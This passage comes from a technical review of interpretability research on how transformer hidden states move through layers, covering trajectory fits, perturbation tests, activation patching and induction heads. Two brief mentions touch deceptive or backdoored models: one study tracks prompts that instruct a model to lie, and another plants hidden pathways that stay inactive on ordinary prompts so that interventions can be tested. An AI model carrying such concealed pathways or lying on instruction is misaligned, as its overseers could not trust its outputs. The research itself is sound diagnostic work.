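The method partly guarantees the good match between predicted and real clouds. Since $R$ and $\Lambda$ come from the real states at both layers, the predicted cloud has exactly the right spread around the origin in every direction, even if each walk ends in the wrong place within it. A linear classifier could barely tell real states from predicted ones (46–61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%), but this tests the cloud, not individual walks. The noise formula suggests that the map follows individual walks poorly. Its variance depends on the target layer but not on the starting layer, so a prediction of layer 19 would be no better from layer 18 than from layer 5.

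The controls are more convincing. With random weights, the paths were straight and almost parallel, and the noise formula failed. When only the upper 12 layers had random weights, the paths stopped at layer 12, apart from spreading out a little. Training therefore creates the shared path. Texts made of random tokens followed a path near that of real texts, so its general course doesn't depend on the text making sense. A linear classifier could still separate the two kinds of text at every layer.

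### Curved steps in 16 dimensions, nearly linear ones in 768

Quemy tested the linear part of this picture with a different kind of trajectory. For each vocabulary token $v$, let $\mathcal{P}(v)$ be the set of positions in the texts where $v$ comes next. The averaged path is

$$h_v^\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(v)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{P}(v)} x_t^\ell$$

If the texts contain "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog", the path for "dog" averages the walks at "the" and "her". It starts at the average of those two words' token vectors, not at the vector for "dog", and ends at the average state from which the model predicts "dog". The path therefore shows how states that lead to the same next word move on average, but it can't show how a token's vector moves away from its own starting point.

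Quemy ran 25,000 Wikipedia articles, cut off at 128 tokens, through Pythia-160M, a decoder with 12 layers and a width of 768, which gave 25,268 paths of 13 points each. Quemy reduced the states to 16 dimensions with PCA and fitted two maps to predict the change at each of the 12 steps between layers. One was affine (a matrix plus a constant). The other was quadratic, with the products of pairs of coordinates as additional inputs. On tokens left out of the fitting, the quadratic map predicted the change better at all 12 steps, explaining a median of 83% of the variance, against 69% for the affine map. It was also more accurate at all 24 steps in the larger Pythia-410M.

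Quemy's control shows that most of this effect comes from the reduction to 16 dimensions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that layers move states nonlinearly. The control replaced the real steps with steps that are affine in all 768 dimensions, applied them to the real states and repeated the contest in 16 dimensions.

| States and steps | Steps where the quadratic map wins | Median advantage in variance explained |
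|---|---|---|
| Real states, real steps | 12 of 12 | 0.083 |
| Real states, affine steps | 12 of 12 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian states, affine steps | 0 of 12 | −0.002 |

Affine steps thus reproduced 88% of the quadratic map's advantage. To see how this can happen, suppose each state has two coordinates, $(u, w)$, all states lie on the curve $w = u^2$, and a step adds $w$ to $u$. The step is linear in the two coordinates, but if we record only $u$, it appears to add $u^2$, which is quadratic. If the states instead formed a Gaussian cloud, the average of $w$ for a given $u$ would be a straight-line function of $u$, so the step would still look linear apart from noise. The apparent bend in Quemy's steps therefore comes mostly from the shape of the cloud of states, combined with a projection that drops 752 coordinates.

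The share of variance that the projection keeps also varies by layer. The 16 dimensions keep 79% in the middle of the network, 52% at the output and only 12% at the start, so results for the lowest layers capture very little of the variation in the actual vectors.

At the full width, an affine map explained 57–91% of the variance in the averaged steps. A neural network that could also fit nonlinear changes explained only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points more. Quemy planted a known nonlinear term to measure how much of it the network recovered, then corrected for what it missed. The corrected non-affine share was 3% for the averaged paths. For 64,000 individual states, it ranged from 2% to 25%, with a median of 17%. Averaging over contexts cancels most of the nonlinear part, much as averaging the two bent walks gave a straight line.

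The paper's title is therefore right about individual states, but the 12 wins out of 12 are weak evidence for it. The full-width result also partly supports Sarfati and colleagues, because a linear map captures most of the average movement, even if it is not the map they used.

### Do the paths lead towards crowded regions?

A drift, whether linear or curved, could follow a simple rule, such as every layer pushing states towards regions where many states already lie. To test this, Quemy estimated the direction of increasing density at each averaged state and checked whether the next step had a positive component along it. It did for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when Quemy paired each step with another token's density direction. In artificial flows built to move towards denser regions, the figure was 100%, so the test would have detected such a movement.

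The result held in 16 to 128 dimensions. A median of 76% of each step's squared length comes from a component that is the same for all tokens. This component could have hidden a weak pull towards dense regions, but removing it didn't change the result. The result is compatible with the clustering theorems for attention because they describe vectors within one text, while Quemy's cloud consists of averages for the whole vocabulary.

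The steps might still lead downhill on some other landscape. A push of $(-x, -y)$ points towards the origin and follows a slope. A push of $(-y, x)$ goes around the origin, and no landscape can produce it, because a state that followed it would go downhill all the way and still return to its starting point. In 16 dimensions, Quemy's best landscape accounted for 55–96% of what the quadratic map explained, depending on the layer, which leaves a rotational part of 4–45%.

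These percentages are rough. Control steps that can't rotate at full width still gave 1–23% after the reduction. At the last step, the share rose from 4% to 19% when Quemy made the penalty on large coefficients a hundred times stronger. Control steps that kept the affine part of the real steps but dropped the nonlinear part rotated almost as much as the real ones (3–42%), so the rotation seems to come mainly from the linear part of the movement.

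Quemy also tried to generate whole paths from the fitted law, starting from real states and adding fresh noise at every layer. The simulated tokens bunched together, and in the middle of the network their spread was 0.53 times that of real tokens. When each simulated token instead kept one real token's sequence of deviations, the spread was realistic in all layers but the last, at 0.93 to 1.19 times the real one. What the law treats as noise is therefore partly persistent, since a token that deviates from the average movement at one layer tends to deviate in a related way at the next. The continuous version of Sarfati and colleagues' model leaves out this persistence because it adds fresh Gaussian noise at every layer.

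### Moving a state and watching whether it returns

Physicists and neuroscientists often test a path by disturbing the system. If the system returns to its usual course, that course is called an attractor. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B. They first recorded the raw trace at the last position of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before every attention and feed-forward sublayer. With depth, neighbouring states became more similar in direction, and the steps between them became longer, most of all in the last third of the network. Both can happen because the states themselves also grow in length.

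They also plotted the value of each coordinate against its rate of change from layer to layer, and counted an average of 10.7 rotations per coordinate. With the layers in random order, the count was close to zero. But any value that rises and falls will usually circle in such a plot, since it moves right while its rate is positive and left while its rate is negative. A random series plotted against its own rates of change would be a better control than a shuffled one.

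For the disturbance test, Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the recorded states to their first two principal components and laid a grid of points over the plane, typically ten by ten. They ran a single prompt ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."), replaced its state at one layer with a grid point and followed the path through the next 12 sublayers. The new state has the grid point's two coordinates and the average value in every other direction, so the replacement not only moves the state but also erases nearly everything specific to the prompt.

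Fernando and Guitchounts give two conflicting accounts of the result, and layer 7 is the only layer where they report recovery in both. According to the preprint, states moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered well, while those moved at layer 0 or 31 often ended far from the normal path. In a conference abstract with the same title, they report a pull back towards the original states at layers 0 and 7, and a systematic flow at later layers that did not lead back.

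Even if the state clearly returned in the plane, it might not have recovered in the other 4,094 dimensions. The test used only one prompt and the descriptions conflict, so it is at best a reason to repeat the experiment with smaller disturbances and many texts. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary in the abstract, and suggest in the preprint that swapping in states from other texts might be more realistic.

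### Reasoning prompts and ambiguous words

Pandey and colleagues asked whether the shape of a path depends on the task. They wrote 150 prompts in five families of 30: names of animals, vehicles and emotions; variations such as "cat" and "a small cat"; analogies; short reasoning problems; and sentences with ambiguous words. They used three models: GPT-2 small (12 layers), TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers).

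The average turning angle was 41–48° for reasoning prompts and 15–18° for the variations, with analogies in between. In untrained models, the families differed by less than 3°. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the angle may measure how demanding a task is.

But the families also differ in length. A variation may be only one or two words, while a reasoning prompt that ranks A above B and B above C, and leaves the model to compare A with C, is well over ten tokens long. Averaging the states over positions gives the first position much more weight in a short prompt, and that position's walk is unusual in many decoders because it serves as an attention sink. The difference in angle could therefore come partly from length. A fairer comparison would use easy and hard prompts with the same number of tokens and leave the first position out of the average.

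For the three categories of names, the convergence index peaked at 0.41–0.58, compared with 0.02–0.03 when the researchers assigned the names to categories at random. They scaled all states to length 1, so the rise doesn't come from vectors getting longer. Names in a category end up closer to each other than to other names. The term "attractor" suggests that they also moved closer together, but checking this requires $D_{\text{within}}$ by itself, which can't be read from the index.

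The experiment on ambiguity compared 15 pairs of sentences, such as "I walked along the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". The ambiguous word's two states started close together and began to separate at about 20–25% of the depth. By the last layer, the distance between them had grown by a factor of about 5 in all three models, compared with 1.1 for pairs with unambiguous words. This would fit a gradual choice of meaning, much of it made after attention has brought in the context.

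The reported numbers have problems, however. The distance in GPT-2 grew from 0.11 to 0.67, a factor of 6.1, but the text gives 5.6, and the figure caption gives 6.5 and attributes it to "mock data". The text also places the start of the separation in GPT-2 at about layer 5 of 12, or 42% of the depth, while the results table gives 22%. The flat result for unambiguous words is surprising. A decoder uses a token's final state to predict the next token, so even an unambiguous word's states should usually move apart in two different sentences.

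The control that puts the layers in random order adds little, because it removes any trend with depth, whatever caused it. The controls that use random category labels and untrained weights are more useful, because they keep the layers in order. The code is public, and the models run on a single consumer graphics card, so others could check the figures easily.

### Measuring distance by token scores

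All the measures so far treat every direction in the space alike. In *Curved Inference*, Manson instead weights directions by how much they change the model's token scores. With $u_w$ for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $w$, the squared distance between two states is

$$\lVert x-y\rVert_G^2 = \sum_w \big(x\cdot u_w - y\cdot u_w\big)^2 = (x-y)\,G\,(x-y)^\top, \qquad G = UU^\top$$

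(Manson writes $U^\top U$ because his matrix has one row per token.) For the three tokens used earlier, the columns of $U$ are river = (3, 0), bank = (1, 1) and money = (0, 2). A step of (1, 0) changes their scores by 3, 1 and 0, so its length is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. A step of (0, 1) changes them by 0, 1 and 2, so its length is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Both steps have an ordinary length of 1, but the first changes the scores more.

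This ties distance to the vocabulary but, like the logit lens, ignores the later layers. Unlike the lens, it also leaves out the final normalisation. A step that raises every token's score equally counts as movement, although the softmax cancels it and the prediction stays the same.

Manson calls the length of a step salience and computes curvature from estimates of the path's velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ at each layer:

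$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert_G^2\,\lVert v\rVert_G^2 - \langle a, v\rangle_G^2}}{\lVert v\rVert_G^3}$$

This is the standard formula from geometry, and for a circle of radius $r$ it gives $1/r$. Unlike the turning angle, it depends on scale, because doubling every vector halves the curvature. This matters for two of Manson's findings. The average curvature was about 2,000 times smaller in Gemma3-1b than in LLaMA3.2-3b, which he interprets as weaker bending. But the changes in step length between prompts were hundreds of times larger in Gemma, so the difference in curvature may mostly reflect scale. He also found a strong negative correlation between salience and curvature in LLaMA (−0.89) and suggests a trade-off between distance and turning. But dividing by the cube of the velocity tends to produce such a correlation even if the angles stay the same.

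The main experiment used 20 sets of five prompts that differ in a word or phrase, such as "practice your delivery" followed by "repeatedly", "nervously" or "desperately". The paths changed from the altered word onwards, as they would in any decoder. Average curvature in LLaMA rose by less than 1% from the neutral prompts to the strongly negative ones. Manson then tested whether strong wording changed the path more than moderate wording. Two of the eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level, both for positive wording in LLaMA. He did not test synonyms, scrambled prompts or random weights, so the effect may come from changing any word rather than from the word's emotional or moral content.

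His check on plotting is useful beyond this experiment. In an earlier version, he measured angles after a UMAP projection, and their median correlation with the angles in the full space was 0.47 for Gemma and −0.25 for LLaMA.

### Which findings other groups have repeated

The best-supported finding is that different texts follow a common course. Three separate groups found this with different models and texts, and two of them used individual walks. Sarfati and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models. The linear map with Gaussian noise worked for most layers in all four, but not for the last layer in the three newer models. Fernando and Guitchounts saw a consistent average path in Llama 3.1 8B, and Quemy found that steps in Pythia have a large common part.

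Studies also partly agree on how the movement changes with depth. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, these matrices mostly rotate vectors in the early layers, but become nearly symmetric in the late layers, where they mainly stretch them. Quemy's fitted maps were also most symmetric at the final layer. In Llama, most of the increase in symmetry comes from the residual connection, which copies the state and is perfectly symmetric. The symmetry measure peaked at 0.70 for the full layer but stayed below about 0.2 at every layer when the residual connection was excluded. The increase therefore largely reflects the earlier finding that late layers add relatively little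 to the running sum.

The same paper reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of these matrices come in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers would have about 99%, so that figure alone isn't evidence of learned structure.

The closest comparison for Pandey and colleagues' result on ambiguous words is in *Representations in Motion*, by Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026). They followed individual prompts through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to lie. In their three examples, the paths started close together and parted at around layer 9, or 28% of the depth. That depth is similar to Pandey and colleagues', but the result is not a replication, because the task is different and the paths were plotted along directions chosen to show the difference between the groups, such as the direction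 from lying to honest prompts.

Yang and colleagues also compared individual paths with averages. They computed the average direction from false to true statements separately for honest and lying prompts. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers and nearly opposite in late ones. They began to diverge at about the depth where the individual paths separated, so in this case averaging preserved the timing of the change. Neither Quemy nor Yang and colleagues retested the disturbance experiment, the link between turning angle and reasoning, or the wording effect Manson reported.

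## What a trace shows about the computation, and how to test it

In a trace of Gemma-2-2B, the vector at "chord" still reads as "chord" at layer 9. This shows only that the vector is near the token vector of "chord". To show that the word can be recovered from the vector, a researcher needs a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states. Only an intervention, which changes the state and measures the effect on the output, can show that the model uses the vector at that depth to keep track of the word.

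Suppose a token's state is (1, 1, 0.1) in sentences about the past and (1, 1, −0.1) in all others, and the first two coordinates match the vector for "bank" from the earlier examples. A trace lists "bank" in both cases, while a probe recovers the tense every time. Whether the model uses the tense depends on the later layers. If they all multiply the third coordinate by zero, changing it has no effect on the output, but if one neuron multiplies it by 100, it may determine the next word.

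Closeness to the token vector doesn't show that later layers use it either, because the residual connection carries it upwards regardless. A linear probe trained on 1,000 states of 4,096 numbers each can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones, so it has to be judged by its accuracy on new states. Brunner and colleagues' learned maps for BERT were probes that passed this test, but they don't show that BERT uses the information they recovered.

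### Activation patching step by step

The most common intervention is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a model's internal values with values saved from a run on a different input. For one point of an encoding walk, the procedure is:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in a controlled way, and a number $m$ to measure, such as the score of one answer minus the score of another.
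2. Run the first prompt and save the state at one position and layer. Record $m_1$.
3. Run the second prompt without changes and record $m_2$.
4. Run the second prompt again. At the chosen position and layer, replace the state with the saved one, then let the remaining layers compute as usual. Record $m_{\text{patched}}$.
5. Compute the effect, and repeat for other layers and positions.

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_2}{m_1 - m_2}$$

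If $m_1 = 3$, $m_2 = -1$ and $m_{\text{patched}} = 2$, the effect is 0.75, so copying the state moved the output three quarters of the way to the first run's result. Above the patched layer, the walk continues from the new state, but attention still uses the other positions of the second prompt, so the output can differ from those of both original runs.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believes a container holds. In one story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The other reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is the first drink, tea.

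The researchers copied the state at the last token, a colon, from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it at a layer above 56 (of 80), the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. But when they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the answer to neither story. This is because the state at these layers specifies which drink to look up (here, the first one) and not the drink itself. Later attention then finds the first drink in the coffee story, which is beer.

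A trace couldn't have shown this. Even if the copied state was close to "tea" at layer 40, that closeness didn't determine the answer. The result covers only cases the model had answered correctly, in stories built from a template. However, Prakash and colleagues also report evidence for the mechanism in two other models and a separate set of stories.

### How a patch can mislead

Patching replaces one state with another, and either removing the old state or inserting the new one can cause the effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing patching as a way to make definitive causal claims.

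*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) separates the two. It uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia 160M scores the repeated name higher than the correct one by an average of 0.753. Replacing the state at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the state from a sentence that had another name there raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920. In the fully trained model, the two replacements lowered it by 4.123 and 4.126. So the original state mattered, but what replaced it made almost no difference. The "beer" result is much harder to explain this way, because a random vector would be unlikely to produce that particular drink.

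A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often create states unlike those ordinary text produces. To study the consequences, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The pathways stayed inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so the models' behaviour was unchanged, but unusual states could activate them.

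In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the researchers trained an intervention to find a direction whose replacement switched the answer. When the pathways were detectable from individual neurons, they supplied most of the answer's margin in 81–100% of the successful cases. In this task, using the distance from the patched state to its nearest natural neighbour to identify false successes was worse than guessing.

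Such false successes seem to be rare in some models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30% in one subject–verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, but that test deliberately excluded the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The check can also miss routes in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

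*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of altering the prompt can also lead to different conclusions. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the altered prompt essentially defines the task, because patching can detect only what differs between the two runs. To see why the metric matters, suppose a patch lowers the score of the correct name, "Mary", from 5 to 3 and the score of "John" from 4 to 1, while an unrelated name stays at 4.5. Mary's lead over John grows from 1 to 2, but the unrelated name now scores higher than both. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also compared the correct name with one that didn't appear in the prompt.

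A patch with no effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the state. Other parts of the network may compensate for the change, or later positions may already have received the same information at lower layers.

### Why a long step can matter less than a short one

Patching tests one replacement at a time. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, propose a measure of how much any small movement would change the prediction. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and $p_\delta$ the probabilities after adding a small vector $\delta$ to the state at layer $\ell$. With $\delta$ written as a column,

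$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top K_\ell\,\delta, \qquad K_\ell = J_\ell^\top F J_\ell, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in the state, carried through all the remaining layers, affects each token's final score. $F$ converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. It gives little weight to tokens with very low probability, and none to a change that raises all scores equally. The two matrices address weaknesses in Manson's distance, which leaves out the later layers and counts an equal rise in all scores as movement.

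Suppose that "fish" and "rest" are the only candidates, each with a probability of 50%. Adding 1 to the state's first coordinate raises the score of "fish" by 2, while adding 1 to the second coordinate raises both scores by 2. A step of (0, 10) raises both scores by 20, so the prediction doesn't change. A step of (0.5, 0) is only a twentieth as long, but it raises the probability of "fish" to 73%. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.125 for this step, and the exact value is 0.120.

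Real pre-norm models have at least one such insensitive direction. Doubling the length of the final state has almost no effect on the prediction, because the last normalisation divides the length out. In a raw trace, the doubling would look like a large movement.

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the measure on open decoders with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. At almost every layer, a push in a sensitive direction changed the output by orders of magnitude more than an equally long push in an insensitive one, and the gap usually widened towards the final layers. The number of sensitive directions was far smaller than the model's width. The test's design partly explains why there is a gap, since $K_\ell$ approximates the same KL divergence that the researchers then measured, but the size of the gap is an empirical result.

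They compared only pushes of equal length, so the conclusion about long and short movements comes from the formula, in which the predicted change grows with the square of the length. If one direction is 10,000 times as sensitive as another, as measured by $K_\ell$, a push in the less sensitive direction must be 100 times as long to produce the same predicted change.

The approximation also holds only for small pushes, and a real step from one layer to the next may be too large for it. Along the most sensitive directions, the approximation became less accurate as the pushes grew. $K_\ell$ concerns only the prediction at a single position, and a direction that doesn't affect the next token may still contain information that the model uses ten tokens later.

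### Can a model learn or recognise a pattern in context?

Singh draws much larger conclusions from his framework, and these need more than traces to support them. One is that no learning or pattern recognition can happen in context, that is, from the text of the prompt while the weights stay fixed. His argument has three premises:

- Attention is the only operation that connects positions, and it gathers similar or associated material.
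- Attention adds up what it gathers, so explicit information about order is lost.
- Training fixes every possible path and its probability, so the prompt only selects a starting point among existing paths.

He applies this to his own grading prompt, whose sections are visible in its similarity map. He says they are visible because their separators have low similarity to everything else, not because the model recognises the sections.

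The premise about fixed paths is true but doesn't support the conclusion. A sorting program is also fixed before it runs, and it can still sort a list it has never been given before. The conclusion depends on whether the fixed weights contain a procedure for using patterns in the prompt.

The premise about order is wrong. The best-known counterexample is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text contains "zebra Tuesday" and, much later, "zebra" again, the head predicts "Tuesday". Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

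1. At "Tuesday", a head in a lower layer attends to the previous position. Its matrix $W_{VO}$ writes "zebra" into a separate part of the vector, so the state now holds both "Tuesday" and "preceded by zebra".
2. At the second "zebra", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "preceded by zebra", and so it attends to "Tuesday".
3. The induction head copies "Tuesday" into the current state, which raises that token's score as the next word.

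The vector preserves the word order, because "Tuesday zebra" would have swapped which part of the vector holds each word. The step that preserves the order depends on $W_{VO}$, the matrix that Singh sets aside because it is fixed. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and this procedure can work for a pair that never occurred in training.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Removing the heads reduced this ability in small models. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

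Later work has tested more abstract patterns. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models sequences of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, the prompt doesn't show which rule applies, and Gemma 2-2B followed ABA only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on ABA rose to 17% after one example and 99% after ten.

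Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with none. This raised accuracy to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. The same two tokens led to different answers depending on which rule the copied outputs came from, while copying from random heads had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching one group of heads worked about equally well when the two prompts had no tokens in common. Those heads therefore passed on largely the rule itself rather than an association between particular tokens.

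This contradicts Singh's claim about pattern recognition, although it comes from a workshop paper on a very simple pair of rules. Whether his claim about learning holds depends partly on what "learning" means. Wessel concludes that the mechanism for following the rules is already in the weights and that the examples supply its input, which is close to Singh's view that the prompt selects from what training put there. No learning happens in context if learning requires a change in the weights, but induction heads and Wessel's experiment both show that it happens if learning includes using a regularity found only in the prompt.

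### Could models do without attention?

Singh also suggests that attention may be unnecessary. He argues that it has no mechanism for determining what is relevant and only adds a preference for associated material. Other architectures gather context without this preference. They performed worse when he wrote, but he expected them to catch up.

His suggestion concerns designs other than the transformer, so a trace of a transformer can't settle it. He doesn't claim that a trained transformer could work without its attention layers, and he acknowledges that its positions would then have no way to interact.

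His account of what attention contributes is too narrow, though, because attention can choose what is relevant. In the drink stories, the state at the colon specifies the first drink, and attention then retrieves it. The learned query and key matrices select that drink's position because of its place in the story, even though "beer" is no more closely associated with a colon than "coffee" is.

Recurrent models carry a fixed-size summary from token to token, which limits how much they can look up this way. A token chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary carries about 15.6 bits of information, so reproducing 1,000 random tokens exactly requires a summary of at least 15,600 bits. Attention avoids this limit by keeping separate vectors for every earlier position, but it needs more memory as the text grows. This gives attention an advantage but doesn't make it indispensable, because many tasks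 don't need exact recall of long passages.

### Singh's tests with averaged contexts

Singh did test one of his larger ideas. In his concept-space theory, a vector can represent a whole sentence or passage in the same space where token vectors represent words. If so, a single vector should be able to replace a passage's tokens, and that vector should be close to the vector of a suitable continuation.

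He used 14 pre-trained models (11 decoder-only and three encoder-decoders) and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the best of four endings to a short text. In the first test, he divided the context into segments, averaged the top-layer vectors in each, and gave the model these averages in place of the original tokens. The model then scored the four endings as usual. In the second test, he reduced the context and the endings to one vector each and picked the ending whose vector had the largest inner product with the context vector.

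| Test | Decoder-only models, best score | Encoder-decoder models, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors replace the context | 85% | about 80% |
| Choice of ending by similarity | 83% | 96% |

The scores are percentages of each model's normal HellaSwag result. No model reached 100% in either test. Singh concludes that the theory is "clearly not proven", but leaves open that models may learn some of this mapping.

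Even the partial success is weaker than it looks. Guessing among four endings gives 25% accuracy, which is 62.5% of the baseline for a model that normally gets 40%. If that model scored 85% of its baseline, its accuracy would be 34%, and it would keep only 60% of its advantage over guessing. Singh also tried about 1,200 variants of the first test and more than 6,000 of the second on a few models, and choosing the best of so many on the same benchmark favours lucky results. An averaged vector could also retain the general topic, which may be enough to rule out some endings.

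The failure to reach 100% is not strong evidence against the theory either, because the first test feeds top-layer vectors into the bottom of the model, which normally receives token vectors. In a decoder, the top-layer vectors have mostly moved towards the next token, and averaging changes them further. Like an unnatural patch, such an input could disrupt the model even if passages do have meaningful vectors. A control that uses averages from an unrelated passage would show how much of the score depends on the context's content.

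### Checks for a study of encoding walks

Singh traced one encoder position and one decoder position, which was enough to suggest a hypothesis. Testing such a hypothesis requires several further checks.

1. Choose many positions before looking at any plots, and take them from different kinds of text. If 90% of 400 independent positions show a pattern, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Positions in the same text are not independent, so 400 positions from one article are worth much less. The first position needs separate treatment.
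2. Compare the result with baselines: random tokens, centred states and the same model with random weights.
3. Use more than one measure of closeness. Where computing time allows, $K_\ell$ can indicate whether a movement is in a direction that affects the prediction.
4. Intervene at the layer where the trace changes and at the layers around it. Patch in a matched state, a state from an unrelated text and a random vector of the same length. If all three have the same effect, the experiment shows that the original state mattered but not which information in it did.
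5. Repeat the test on new prompts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends several sets of prompts for patching experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with the removal of components.

Gemma may shift late from the current token to the next one because later positions still use information about the current word. The same method could test this explanation. A researcher could replace the state at "chord" with the state at "melody" from a matching sentence, one layer at a time, and measure how much the probability of the model writing "melody" later in the text increases. If the explanation is right, the patch should keep raising that probability until close to layer 17, where the shift occurs. If the patch stops having an effect at layer 5, later positions no longer use the word's state from that layer on, and the late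 shift must have another cause.
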